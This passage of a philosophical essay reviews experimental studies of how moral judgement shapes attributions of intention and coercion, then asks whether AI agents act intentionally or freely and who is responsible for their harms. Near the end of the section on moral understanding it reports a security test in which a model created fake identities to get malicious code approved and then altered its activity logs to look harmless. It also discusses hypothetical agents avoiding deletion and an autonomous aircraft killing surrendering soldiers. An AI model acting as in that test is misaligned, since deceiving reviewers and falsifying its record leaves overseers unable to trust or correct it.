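| A man absent-mindedly drums on the table during a lecture | No | Yes | Blame |

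Zardai's rule limits praise more than blame. He allows blame even for some acts that are neither intentional nor voluntary, so blame is possible under every combination. Aristotle may have had a counterexample to Zardai's condition for praise. Suppose a father crawls through the streets because a tyrant will otherwise kill his children. He crawls intentionally but under compulsion, and we may well admire him for it. Zardai could say that we admire him for saving his children, which he does willingly, but then the rule depends heavily on how we describe the act.

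The rule also doesn't explain why people in Knobe's study called the harm intentional, though it shows why they might blame the chairman for it. Zardai thinks they were wrong to call it intentional. He suggests that they said "intentionally" to express that the chairman deserved blame, because they had no opportunity to say that he acted *voluntarily*. But Knobe had also asked them how much blame the chairman deserved, so they could have expressed this in their answer to that question.

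Zardai says he has not tested his explanation. One could test it by asking one group only whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and a second group both that and whether he harmed it voluntarily. If Zardai is right, far fewer people in the second group should call the harm intentional.

The review *The Knobe Effect* divides the rival explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. One explanation of the second kind is that the badness of the harm distorts people's answers. In a reply to two critics, Adams and Steadman, Knobe notes that they accept his findings about how people use the word "intentionally" but question how much this use can tell us.

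Shaun Nichols and Joe Ulatowski, by contrast, think people have two conceptions of intentional action. On one, an act is intentional if the agent wanted to do it, and on the other, if he knew he was doing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chairman knows about the side effect in both stories and wants it in neither. Something must also lead people to consider his knowledge when the effect is bad and his wishes when it is good.

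Frank Hindriks suggests that our notion of intentional action is partly normative, in that it concerns what people should do. A point that Zardai uses to explain blame could help to develop this idea. The chairman who does harm knows of a reason against the programme and goes ahead anyway, whereas the chairman who helps has no such reason to ignore. This seems a more promising explanation than mere distortion, because it identifies a real difference between the two decisions.

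An experiment by Steven Sverdlik, which Zardai describes, also suggests that people care about the agent's attitude. In the scenario, a man has to mow his lawn early in the morning and knows that this will wake his neighbours. More people said he woke the neighbours intentionally when he didn't regret it than when he did.

### Was the captain forced?

In a 1983 experiment by Reeder and Spores, people judged a man who, while out with his date, found a box of money for charity in a pizza parlour. She asked him either to make a donation or to steal the money, and he did what she asked. People were reluctant to conclude that he was a good person when he donated, since he might only have wanted to please her, but they readily concluded that he was a bad person when he stole.

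These answers make sense if people treat acts as evidence about character, since few decent men would rob a charity, while almost any man might give to one to please his date.

Phillips and Knobe, in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom* (2009), argue that people may also see less pressure on someone when what he does is morally bad. They gave 52 people in a shopping mall in North Carolina a version of Aristotle's storm. In one story, a captain can stop his ship from capsizing only by throwing his wife's expensive cargo overboard. In the other, he can do so only by throwing his wife overboard. People rated their agreement with the statement that he "was forced" to do it, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife. The cargo rating is only slightly above the midpoint of 4, which fits Aristotle's view that such acts are a mix of voluntary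 and involuntary.

Another 56 people read about a hospital whose rules require doctors to follow the orders of the chief of surgery. The chief orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. In one version, the doctor dislikes the patient and doesn't want her to be cured, but knows that the drug will cure her. In the other, he likes her and wants her to recover, but knows that the drug will kill her. He prescribes the drug in both versions. People agreed more that the rules forced him to prescribe the drug when it would cure the patient (4.9) than when it would kill her (2.9).

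Phillips and Knobe believe people decide whether someone was forced by asking whether he had another option. They tend to treat that option as open if it seems right and closed if it seems bad. To test this, Phillips and Knobe gave the hospital stories to 60 more people and asked whether they agreed that the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing. Average agreement was 5.5 when the drug cured the patient and 2.9 when it killed her.

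But the captain's two stories differ in what he sacrifices, some cargo in one and a human life in the other, as well as in whether he does wrong. Hyman holds that what a person sacrifices affects whether he was compelled, and if people use "forced" in a similar way, their answers are sensible.

The hospital stories are better matched, because the rules are the same in both and so, as far as we are told, is the trouble the doctor would face for refusing. But both questions began "Given the rules of the hospital", and few people would think that a rule about following orders obliges a doctor to kill his patient. Participants' answers may reflect different views of what the rules require rather than of the pressure on the doctor.

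### Wanting to do what you are forced to do

Frankfurt held that a threat doesn't reduce someone's responsibility if he acts entirely for his own reasons. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether ordinary people agree. In their stories, a man named Bill has found out that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize their flight home from a holiday, hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank.

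In some versions, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and does it without reluctance. In others, he has decided to forgive the couple and is horrified by what he has to do. The versions also vary in how constrained Bill is. Under moderate constraint, there are only three nervous hijackers and troops surround the plane, so Bill has some chance of resisting. Under high constraint, there are eight hijackers, who will kill Bill, Frank and ten other passengers if Bill refuses.

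The first experiment tested these four versions on 72 students from philosophy classes. Some philosophers objected that Bill could still have refused, so a second experiment, with 48 such students, added a drug that makes him obey any order. The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death. The averages for moderate and high constraint combine both experiments.

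| | Moderate constraint | High constraint | Obedience drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill doesn't want to kill Frank | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

In a third experiment, 48 other students rated how free Bill was to do something else. The averages were 5.21 for moderate constraint, 3.08 for high constraint and 1.98 for the drug. These students also read a version without hijackers, in which Bill buys a gun and shoots Frank in a back street. His average ratings in that version were 6.63 for freedom and 6.44 for responsibility.

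People evidently considered both the pressure on Bill and his attitude. On average, they even rated him slightly more responsible when he was willing but had machine guns pointed at him than when he was horrified but had a chance to resist. This result is close to Frankfurt's view, and it also fits Hyman's, since a man who was eager to shoot may not have acted *out of* compulsion.

These results agree only partly with Frankfurt. The average responsibility rating for the willing Bill fell from 5.49 under moderate constraint to 4.81 under high constraint. On Frankfurt's view, the number of guns pointing at Bill should make no difference if he would have shot Frank anyway. People may have suspected that the guns did influence him, or they may think that having no alternative reduces responsibility even when it isn't why a person acts.

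The results for the drug are harder to interpret. Bill watches his hand move and feels like a puppet, so his wish to kill Frank hardly seems to explain the shot. Students still rated him one point more responsible when he had that wish. But both averages are below the midpoint of the scale, and only about eight of the 48 participants read each of the six versions. The students may also have held his earlier murder plan against him.

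### Free will in good and bad acts

Several experiments suggest that people see bad acts as freer than good ones. Clark, Shniderman and colleagues (2018), in *Are morally good actions ever free?*, asked how both compare with neutral acts. They gave 175 students a news report in which a thief steals expensive lasers from a children's cancer hospital, a donor gives them to the hospital, or an administrator buys them for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the thief's free will at 6.05 on average, the donor's at 5.71 and the administrator's at 4.56. The difference between the thief and the donor was too small to be statistically reliable, but both were rated clearly higher than the administrator.

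Clark and colleagues suggest that people see an act as freer because they want to punish or reward it. But buying equipment is presumably part of the administrator's job, while nobody has to steal lasers or give them away, so the students may have seen the purchase as less free because he had less choice about it.

In another experiment, people read a newspaper article about research that cast doubt on free will, and then rated the quality of the science. The 207 people in the analysis rated it 3.18 out of 7 when the article said the findings meant we shouldn't punish people for behaving badly, 3.48 when it said we shouldn't praise them for behaving well, and 3.77 when it said they weren't responsible for everyday choices such as what to wear. Only the difference between the punishment and everyday-choice versions was statistically reliable. This is better evidence that the wish to punish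 can influence what people believe, because the research was the same in every version.

Clark and colleagues then gave 451 students, and later 784 people online, a story about a store manager named John. In one version he steals from his company, and in the other he gives up his bonus to pay for a scheme that increases its profits. Both groups rated John's free will slightly higher when he stole than when he gave up his bonus. The average ratings out of 9 were 8.52 and 7.86 among the students, and 8.14 and 7.85 online.

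How outraged or uplifted people felt predicted their ratings. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the amount of money involved ($24,000 or $9.2 million) made no difference, nor did whether the punishment or reward would become public. When John did good, people also thought him freer if they believed his act had taken more willpower, but willpower mattered little when he stole.

Even so, we can't tell from these correlations whether people were outraged because they thought John acted freely, or thought he acted freely because they were outraged. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their laser experiment, where their statistical model fitted the data whichever direction of influence they assumed. They think both directions are likely.

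Strong feelings may affect opinions about determinism too. Nichols and Knobe asked people about an imaginary universe in which earlier causes determine everything that happens. According to Kimbrough, 86% said nobody in this universe could be fully morally responsible for their actions. But when other people read about a man there who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72% said he was fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe think people hold an incompatibilist theory, but emotional stories lead them to compatibilist verdicts. The story may have distorted people's judgement or made them think harder about what responsibility involves.

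People's judgements also depend on the kind of cause. *Explaining Away Responsibility*, by Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz, reports experiments in which people excused bad behaviour more when the explanation was physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, than when it was based on experience, such as abusive parents. With a physiological explanation, they were more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to think that willpower or character had anything to do with it.

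This suggests that people have something like the ability to will in mind when they excuse someone. But they may be too quick to conclude that the person lacked it. We don't choose our brain chemistry or our parents, and a person with a chemical imbalance may still be able to recognise a reason and act on it.

### How it feels to obey an order

People who have done harm under orders sometimes say that they didn't feel responsible. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) investigated whether this is more than an excuse. In two experiments, they measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, in people ordered to cause another participant financial loss or physical pain.

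Caspar and colleagues thought that social norms bias people's answers about how responsible they felt, so the researchers asked participants to estimate the time between their action and its outcome. People usually feel that an action and its effect are closer together in time when they act voluntarily. This effect was weaker under coercion, which suggests that participants felt less that their actions were their own.

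But people can feel less in control than they are. A clerk who empties the till at gunpoint may feel as if someone else were moving his hands, even though he has weighed the danger and decided to hand over the money. According to Discover Magazine's *Milgram Revisited*, Caspar and colleagues themselves wrote that society needs protection from harm whether or not the people who cause it experienced agency at the time.

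People may differ in how accountable they feel when acting under orders. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of people giving shocks, either under orders or by free choice. They suggest that activity in the middle of the frontal lobes, perhaps related to planning and carrying out actions, may help people keep a sense of accountability under coercion. It would be odd to blame someone who kept that sense more than someone who did the same thing under the same order but felt detached from it.

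### Bias or part of the concept?

These experiments leave two explanations for why moral judgement affects people's use of words such as "forced" and "intentional". People may have a purely factual concept and apply it badly when they are angry, or moral considerations may be part of the concept itself. Knobe defends the second view in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*. He argues that people don't make sense of one another as scientists would, because moral considerations are part of the basic abilities they use to do it.

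*Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* reports similar effects on whether people think someone caused an outcome, and whether they think he did something or merely allowed it to happen. It tries to explain these effects together by looking at which alternatives people treat as relevant. If this explanation is right, it may account both for why people say that the captain wasn't forced to drown his wife and for why they say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

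Moral judgement is probably part of the concept of being forced, because whether the captain had an acceptable alternative is, as Hyman grants, an ethical question. Someone who gave the same answer for the cargo and the wife would have misunderstood the question. But if people thought the captain was physically less able to throw cargo overboard because they disapproved of his doing it, they would clearly be mistaken, since their disapproval has no effect on his strength.

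It is harder to settle whether people use "intentional" correctly. For both Anscombe and Davidson, whether an act is intentional depends on the agent's reasons, and the chairman's reason is profit in both stories. On either account, the 82% who said he harmed the environment intentionally are mistaken, or at least using the word loosely. But if the chairman counts as acting intentionally because he knowingly set aside a reason against the programme, people may have noticed something that these accounts leave out. We could show the same people both stories and let them change their answers. If most of them still treated the two cases differently, and could say why, it would be harder to call the difference a bias.

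Even if moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action, it can lead a court or disciplinary hearing to count the badness of a harm twice. A juror might call a side effect intentional because it was so bad, and then blame the defendant more because he acted intentionally. It would be safer to ask whether the defendant aimed at the harm or only expected it, and to consider separately how bad it was.

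## Can an AI agent act intentionally, freely and from a will of its own?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. Many current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. Suppose a bank gives an agent the job of paying its customers' bills, and the agent transfers £20,000 of a customer's savings to a swindler who sent a forged invoice. The manager might say that the agent thought the invoice was genuine and decided to pay it, but people also say, without meaning it literally, that a lift has decided to stop at every floor.

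*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a group of capacities that come in degrees. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, compares possible actions, plans, learns from results, and does all this more or less without outside control. By this standard, even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room is an agent to a modest degree. Coding agents such as Claude Code have far more of these capacities, and companies already use them. People still set most of the final goals, while the agents work out the steps. For example, the bank tells its payment agent to pay bills, but not which records to check or in what order.

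### Explaining a system by its goals

For both Anscombe and Davidson, people act intentionally when they act for reasons, so we first have to ask whether a machine has reasons at all. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict this way is, by definition, an intentional system. List treats a successful explanation only as evidence that something is an intentional system, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

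The test is stricter in an earlier version of the paper, List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), which asks whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an intentional agent. The later version asks only for good explanatory reasons to do so, but List still doesn't count a system as making choices unless that view explains it clearly better than the alternatives. It is simpler to describe a thermostat's switch than to say that the thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. List thinks we can also explain a chess program without beliefs and desires, by describing it as a fixed rule that takes it from each position to the next.

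The payment agent is harder to describe in this way. The manager couldn't work out from a list of the billions of calculations inside it why it paid the forged invoice and rejected a genuine one. He could understand why if he learned that the agent relied on the supplier's name, and that the name matched on the forged invoice. This explanation also suggests that the agent would have refused to pay if the swindler had misspelt the name.

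Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that only produce words likely to fit the words they receive. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, List replies that a system may get better at predicting text by forming accurate representations of the world, so whether it has beliefs is largely a question for experiment. He cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably track places and dates. This is some evidence of beliefs, if a belief is just a representation of how things are. It is less informative about whether the models have goals.

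A weakness of the test is that what we need to explain a system depends partly on us. If engineers found a short, purely mechanical description of the payment agent next year, we would have to stop calling it an intentional agent, although nothing in it had changed. List could reply that it had never been one, and that we had only had good grounds for thinking it was. That reply is consistent, but it makes any verdict about today's systems provisional.

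The test also doesn't show what a system does intentionally. If the payment agent is an intentional agent, it paid an invoice intentionally but didn't intentionally pay a swindler, which puts it in the same position as the clerk who misread the account number.

### Measuring a driver's intention

We can also look for intention in a pattern of behaviour. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), does this for systems that make a sequence of decisions. The method needs a model that covers every relevant situation, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation. It also needs the system's policy, the rule that determines what the system does in each situation.

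For a given outcome, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, we work out three probabilities. *P*max is the probability of a collision if the car followed the policy most likely to cause one, *P*min is the probability under the policy least likely to cause one, and *P* is the probability under the car's actual policy. The "intention quotient" is then:

(*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at one moment the car could make the probability of a collision as low as 10% or as high as 60%, and that its own policy makes it 50%. The quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1), or 0.8, so the car is behaving much like one that is trying to hit somebody. Cano Córdoba calls the denominator, here 0.5, "agency": the difference the car could make to the outcome. If the road were so icy that the probability stayed between 30% and 40% whatever the car did, we could infer little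 from its behaviour.

Cano Córdoba judges a whole drive by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to moments of high agency. Suppose the car has a quotient of 0.2 on the ice, where its agency is 0.1. The weighted average for the two moments is (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.6, which is 0.7.

The thesis tests the method on a simulated collision at a crossing, where a parked truck hides the pedestrian and a puddle makes the road slippery. Cano Córdoba programmed one driver to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. In the original scene its quotient was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, too low for a conclusion. The method therefore examines similar scenes, with less water on the road, for example, or no truck. It stops when average agency reaches 0.5 and the quotient is either at least 0.75, which counts as evidence of intention, or at most 0.25, which counts as evidence against it. A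 comparison of three drivers gave these results:

| Driver | Scenes examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intention |

These are the right answers, although Cano Córdoba designed the drivers to differ in this way and calls the thresholds arbitrary. The method is useful because it compares what a system did with what it could have done, and doesn't rely on the system's descriptions of itself. But the simulated street had only about 120,000 possible situations. It would be far harder to list the situations a payment agent might meet, or to specify its policy for each.

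The measure also leaves out beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80. The car would show evidence of intentional speeding in slow zones, even though it was trying to keep to the limit. A clerk who always read a 3 as an 8 would likewise seem to send money to the wrong people on purpose. The thesis replies that the faulty car is "functionally equivalent" to one that speeds intentionally. That equivalence may justify taking the car off the road, but for Anscombe and Davidson it doesn't make the speeding intentional.

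Side effects cause a similar difficulty. Anscombe's man at the pump makes the deaths as likely as he can by pumping, whether he wants to kill the household or only wants his wages, so his quotient is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether he still pumped when the house was empty. The same kind of comparison helps with the drivers, since one that is out to cause harm waits until the pedestrian is exposed, while a reckless one drives the same way wherever she is.

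### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't be morally responsible for anything because they lack the kind of free will that responsibility requires, which is the ability to commit oneself to what one does. According to Keshet, an agent can do this only if it has thoughts that mean something to it and can regard its actions as its own.

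The argument depends on "intentionality", which in this debate means being *about* something rather than acting on purpose. When a woman sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", her thought is about the dog and means something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. In Keshet's view, a language model's text, like the thermometer's reading, has only derived intentionality.

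A language model produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, then usually picks one by a weighted lottery, called sampling, so the same request can lead to different replies. Keshet is right that a lottery isn't a choice. But operators can make the model always pick the most probable token instead, and this would hardly make it any more or less of an agent. If there is any choosing, it happens earlier, when the model calculates the probabilities. Suppose the name on an invoice is misspelt and the payment agent gives "reject" a probability of 99.9%. We want to know why the probability is that high, and the lottery doesn't explain it.

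Keshet also relies on how developers train language models, and describes this as teaching them to predict the next token in human-written text. This is only the first stage for many current models. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the developers' software adjusts it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Keshet says that sampling plays no part in training, which is untrue of this stage. A coding agent whose score depends on whether its programs run learns from the results of its actions as well as from which words tend to follow others.

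This weakens one of Keshet's supporting arguments, that the words in a language model relate only to other words and not to the world. Keshet answers a similar point about models that process images and sound by citing studies in which such models neglect the images and make things up. But those studies show only that the models' contact with the world is poor, not that they have none.

None of this proves that anything means something *to* a language model. But Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a purely physical basis, so describing a model's mechanism isn't enough to rule it out. A description of neurons firing doesn't mention meaning either. Keshet would need to say what brains do that these models don't. Without that, the argument is a reason to doubt that a model's states mean anything to it, but not proof that they don't.

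Someone could also accept Keshet's conclusion about responsibility and still hold that the payment agent acts intentionally. List uses "belief" and "desire" in a sense that can apply to a system that experiences nothing, and he thinks free will doesn't require consciousness. In this sense, some current agents probably act intentionally. But if "intentional" means that the reasons for an action matter to the agent, we don't yet have good evidence that any current agent acts intentionally.

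### What could threaten a machine?

If Olsaretti is right to judge alternatives by well-being, a system can be under constraint only if things can go well or badly for it.

An instruction doesn't constrain anyone by itself. If a manager tells a clerk to pay a bill, the clerk is under pressure only if refusing would leave her worse off. The bank's instruction gives the payment agent a goal but attaches no penalty to ignoring it, so it isn't a threat by Nozick's baseline test.

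Training rewards work differently from wages. When an output scores well, the training software changes the numbers inside the model so that similar outputs become more likely, whether or not the model knows about the score or wants it. The swindler who offered Joan £5 million to falsify a record gave her a reason that she could weigh against the harm to the customer, whereas training changes how a system weighs reasons. If developers have trained the payment agent to favour prompt payment, nothing forces it to pay promptly once it is at work. It resembles Wendy, who stays in her fenced city because she likes it there, except that somebody arranged the agent's preference.

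Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares this kind of design to covert manipulation. The machine may choose its actions, but its designers have fixed the beliefs and desires behind its choices, so we should excuse it as we would a secretly manipulated person. This serious objection concerns the source of the machine's beliefs and desires, not constraint in Olsaretti's sense, since a manipulated agent may have acceptable alternatives that it doesn't want. Courtenage's machine is more like Ernie, whom the goddess Diana created to commit a murder. People who hold Ernie responsible need another reason to excuse the machine.

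A penalty is more like a threat when the system represents it and tries to avoid it. Suppose the swindler writes to the payment agent, "Pay this invoice or I will have you deleted", and the agent pays because it predicts that refusing will get it deleted. This has the form of a threat, but a chess program also represents the loss of its queen and moves to avoid it, and nobody thinks its opponent has coerced it. Losing a queen doesn't leave the program worse off in any way that matters to it.

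Whether anything can matter to the payment agent depends on what makes anyone worse off. If being worse off requires suffering, the agent must be able to feel, and Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences. If having a desire frustrated is enough, an agent without feelings might be made worse off, but the desire would have to be more than a step in someone else's task. An agent that avoids deletion only because it has bills left to pay is protecting the bank's interests. We could test whether that is its only reason by telling it that another agent will take over the bills and seeing whether it still tries to avoid deletion.

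A third view starts from biology. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes "enactivist" accounts, on which a real agent has standards that come from what it needs to stay in existence. A hungry fox has something at stake even if nobody has given it a goal, whereas the payment agent doesn't waste away if it leaves the bills unpaid.

An AI agent would therefore be coerced if somebody threatened it with something that would be bad for it regardless of any task it had been given, if it had no acceptable alternative, and if it gave in for that reason. Current agents may meet the last condition, but there is little evidence that they meet the first. A huge reward wouldn't constrain an agent, for the same reason that it doesn't constrain people. If training had fixed an agent on its score so firmly that nothing else could affect what it did, the fault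 would be in its ability to respond to reasons.

A threat can still affect whether an AI agent acts rightly. Suppose a robber points a gun at a human clerk and orders the payment agent to transfer £20,000. Paying is right whether or not anything matters to the agent, so the threat can justify the payment even if the agent can't be a victim of coercion. But the threat doesn't excuse an agent to which nothing matters, because that agent would lose nothing of its own by refusing.

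### Functional free will

List says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and its intentions control what it does.

An intention controls an action if the agent wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. My intention to vote "yes" controls my arm, for example, unlike a reflex, which no intention of mine controls. We could test the payment agent by changing its goal from paying valid bills to holding all payments and seeing whether the payments stop.

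Alternative possibilities seem harder to find in a machine whose software may be deterministic. List replies that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Even if the state of every circuit allows only one result, the payment agent's beliefs and goals may be compatible with either paying the invoice or querying it. List thinks free will requires alternatives only at the level of beliefs and goals, for people as well as for machines.

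An incompatibilist will object that the second description just leaves out the details that settle the matter. A coin can land either way if we ignore exactly how somebody tossed it, but the coin has no choice. List can answer that a coin isn't an agent, so we don't need to mention its options to explain where it lands. This reply is fair, but it depends mostly on the first condition. He himself argues that explaining something as an intentional agent requires us to assume that it has alternatives.

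The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela goes further and says that some AI agents already meet all three conditions. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his examples are Voyager, an agent that runs on a language model and plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Such agents combine a language model with memory and planning, set goals for themselves, and change their tactics according to the results. Martela argues that we can explain their behaviour only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He concludes that they have "functional free will", but he doesn't claim that they are conscious or have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

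Spitenik is weak evidence, because a fictional drone has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. Voyager is a better example, though choosing what to build in a game requires much less than choosing whom to pay. List agrees with Martela's general approach but doesn't claim that any current system has free will. He rejects the split between functional and physical free will because it may suggest that the functional kind is inferior. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents.

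Even if both are right, free will in List's sense requires less than the ability to will that we look for before blaming someone. List thinks great apes probably have it. A two-year-old who grabs a banknote seems to have it too, since he wants the banknote, could leave it alone, and wouldn't have grabbed it if he hadn't wanted it. Such action is close to what Aquinas called imperfectly voluntary. List and Martela both accept that free will isn't sufficient for moral responsibility. List considers it necessary, but thinks responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought.

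### Goals, endorsement and moral understanding

One objection to ascribing a will to AI agents is that people supply their goals. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, discusses Deborah Johnson's view that whatever intentionality an artefact has comes entirely from its designers and users. This view fits a search engine well but fits AlphaZero less well, because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and found moves that Chai and Railton call entirely novel. The objection about goals still applies to AlphaZero, though, because it didn't choose to play chess.

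People don't choose all their goals either. Aquinas thought our nature gives us our most general ends, and a bank clerk takes most of her daily goals from her employer. She differs from AlphaZero because she can drop a goal when she finds a good reason to. If she discovered that a customer's payments were financing child exploitation, she could refuse to send them. Chatbots also refuse some requests, but Courtenage could reply that the developers designed the refusals too. He allows that a machine might have enough freedom for us to hold it responsible if its designers specified its aims only loosely.

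Upbringing raises the same problem, since parents shape what their children care about. The difference between upbringing and training may be one of degree. A child grows up under many influences, some of which conflict, and can later question what her parents taught her. Her parents also cannot retrain her the way a developer can retrain a model.

A second objection is that AI agents don't endorse their goals. In Frankfurt's terms, they may be clever "wantons" with no view about which of their desires should move them. Keshet's example is a model that says in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and can't reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but we can remind a clerk of what she said yesterday and ask her to stand by it. Chai and Railton add that chatbots have no unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness.

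An agent with a lasting memory might do better, and we could check whether the values it professes affect what it does. But blame doesn't require endorsement, since the accomplice who never questioned her greed is still to blame. If the payment agent endorses nothing, it may not be a person in Frankfurt's sense, but this alone doesn't exempt it from blame.

The objection that AI agents lack moral understanding is stronger, because reasons-responsiveness, as Fischer and Ravizza define it, includes recognising some moral reasons. Suppose the payment agent is about to empty an account to pay a bill and finds a note saying that the customer needs the money for an operation tomorrow. A sleepwalker would ignore it, but a current agent might well stop and ask the manager what to do.

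Keshet would call this a simulation of moral reasoning. That would be fair if the agent responded to such reasons only in familiar cases. If it responded to them consistently, including in new cases and when its instructions conflicted with them, it would be harder to say what it lacked apart from feeling. But according to Keshet, studies have found that language models don't reliably follow human patterns of moral reasoning. Fourie describes a security test in which an unreleased model created fake identities to get malicious code approved and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent that behaves like this may be able to predict people's objections, but it doesn't treat them as reasons to stop.

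### Machines and companies

List compares AI systems with companies, which are also artificial and have no consciousness of their own. Economists explain what a company does by its aims and options, much as they explain what a person does. Kendy Hess, whom List quotes, argues that companies act from their own motives, respond to reasons and are morally responsible for what they do, even though they can look like puppets of outside forces.

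Manuel Velasquez disagrees, and his argument resembles Keshet's about language models. As Fourie explains, Velasquez holds that only individual people have intrinsic intentionality, because only they have conscious minds, and that companies have only "as if" intentionality. So anyone who thinks companies can be responsible needs a reason to deny that machines can be, other than that they have no minds of their own or that people made them for a purpose.

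Courtenage explains this by pointing out that companies have people in them. The founders of a bank design its aims and procedures, as developers design a machine, but the bank's decisions depend on members who can make their own free choices. If a bank's policy leads it to cheat pensioners, a clerk can see that this is wrong and complain, and the directors can change the policy. The bank can also respond to threats and penalties, since its owners and staff have something to lose.

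Unlike a company, the payment agent has no members. If paying bills promptly leads it to cheat pensioners, it will stop only if its training has made it sensitive to moral reasons, or if somebody at the bank notices. The comparison with companies supports List's claim that something without consciousness can act intentionally, but it gives much less support to the idea that such a thing could be responsible on its own, because a company's grasp of moral reasons seems to come from its people.

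## Who is responsible for what an AI agent does?

If a bank's payment agent sends £20,000 of a customer's savings to a swindler, it makes little sense to blame the agent, because there is little evidence that it responds reliably to moral reasons. The customer may blame the manager who put it to work, the bank, or the company that built it. Some philosophers think there may be a "responsibility gap" in such cases, meaning that a machine has caused harm but we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

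### Two arguments for a gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts with ordinary machines. If a man uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house, he is responsible, because he knew what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In each case, whoever had control is responsible.

Matthias thinks that people are responsible for an action only if they know the facts surrounding it, can freely form a decision, and can choose among suitable alternatives. He argues that the makers and operators of machines that keep learning while in use lack this control. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed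 its own settings since leaving the factory. In another, a pet robot learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or it may have meant to frighten other soldiers. Sparrow argues that we can't justly hold the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death.

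The two arguments use "voluntary" in different senses:

| Premise | Sense of "voluntary" | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias: a responsible person knows the facts surrounding the act | Intentional | Careless people can be to blame for what they didn't know |
| Matthias: she can freely form a decision | Willed | Makers and operators can do this |
| Matthias: she has suitable alternatives | Unconstrained | Makers can usually test for longer or sell something else |
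| Matthias: nobody can predict what a learning machine will do | Intentional | People may foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing the event |
| Sparrow: an autonomous machine acts from its own ends | Willed, by the machine | It may not have enough of a will |
| Sparrow: nobody else is responsible for what it does | Willed, by the machine | Two agents can be responsible for one harm |

### What people set going

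The simplest reply is that people are responsible for what they knowingly or carelessly start. Anscombe's speeding driver can't predict whom he will hit, but he can foresee that he may hit someone. Similarly, a company that sells a robot able to invent new ways of running can foresee that the robot may collide with a child. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". It seems to be the main point, because selling the lift was the manufacturer's voluntary act.

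This reply leaves some harms for which nobody is to blame. Matthias describes a program used to detect lung cancer where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms as a result. A healthy patient wrongly diagnosed with cancer may suffer badly even though everybody acted sensibly. But the same can happen with a careful doctor, so this kind of accident is familiar. Such cases would be more worrying if they were very common, or if manufacturers could use them to hide carelessness.

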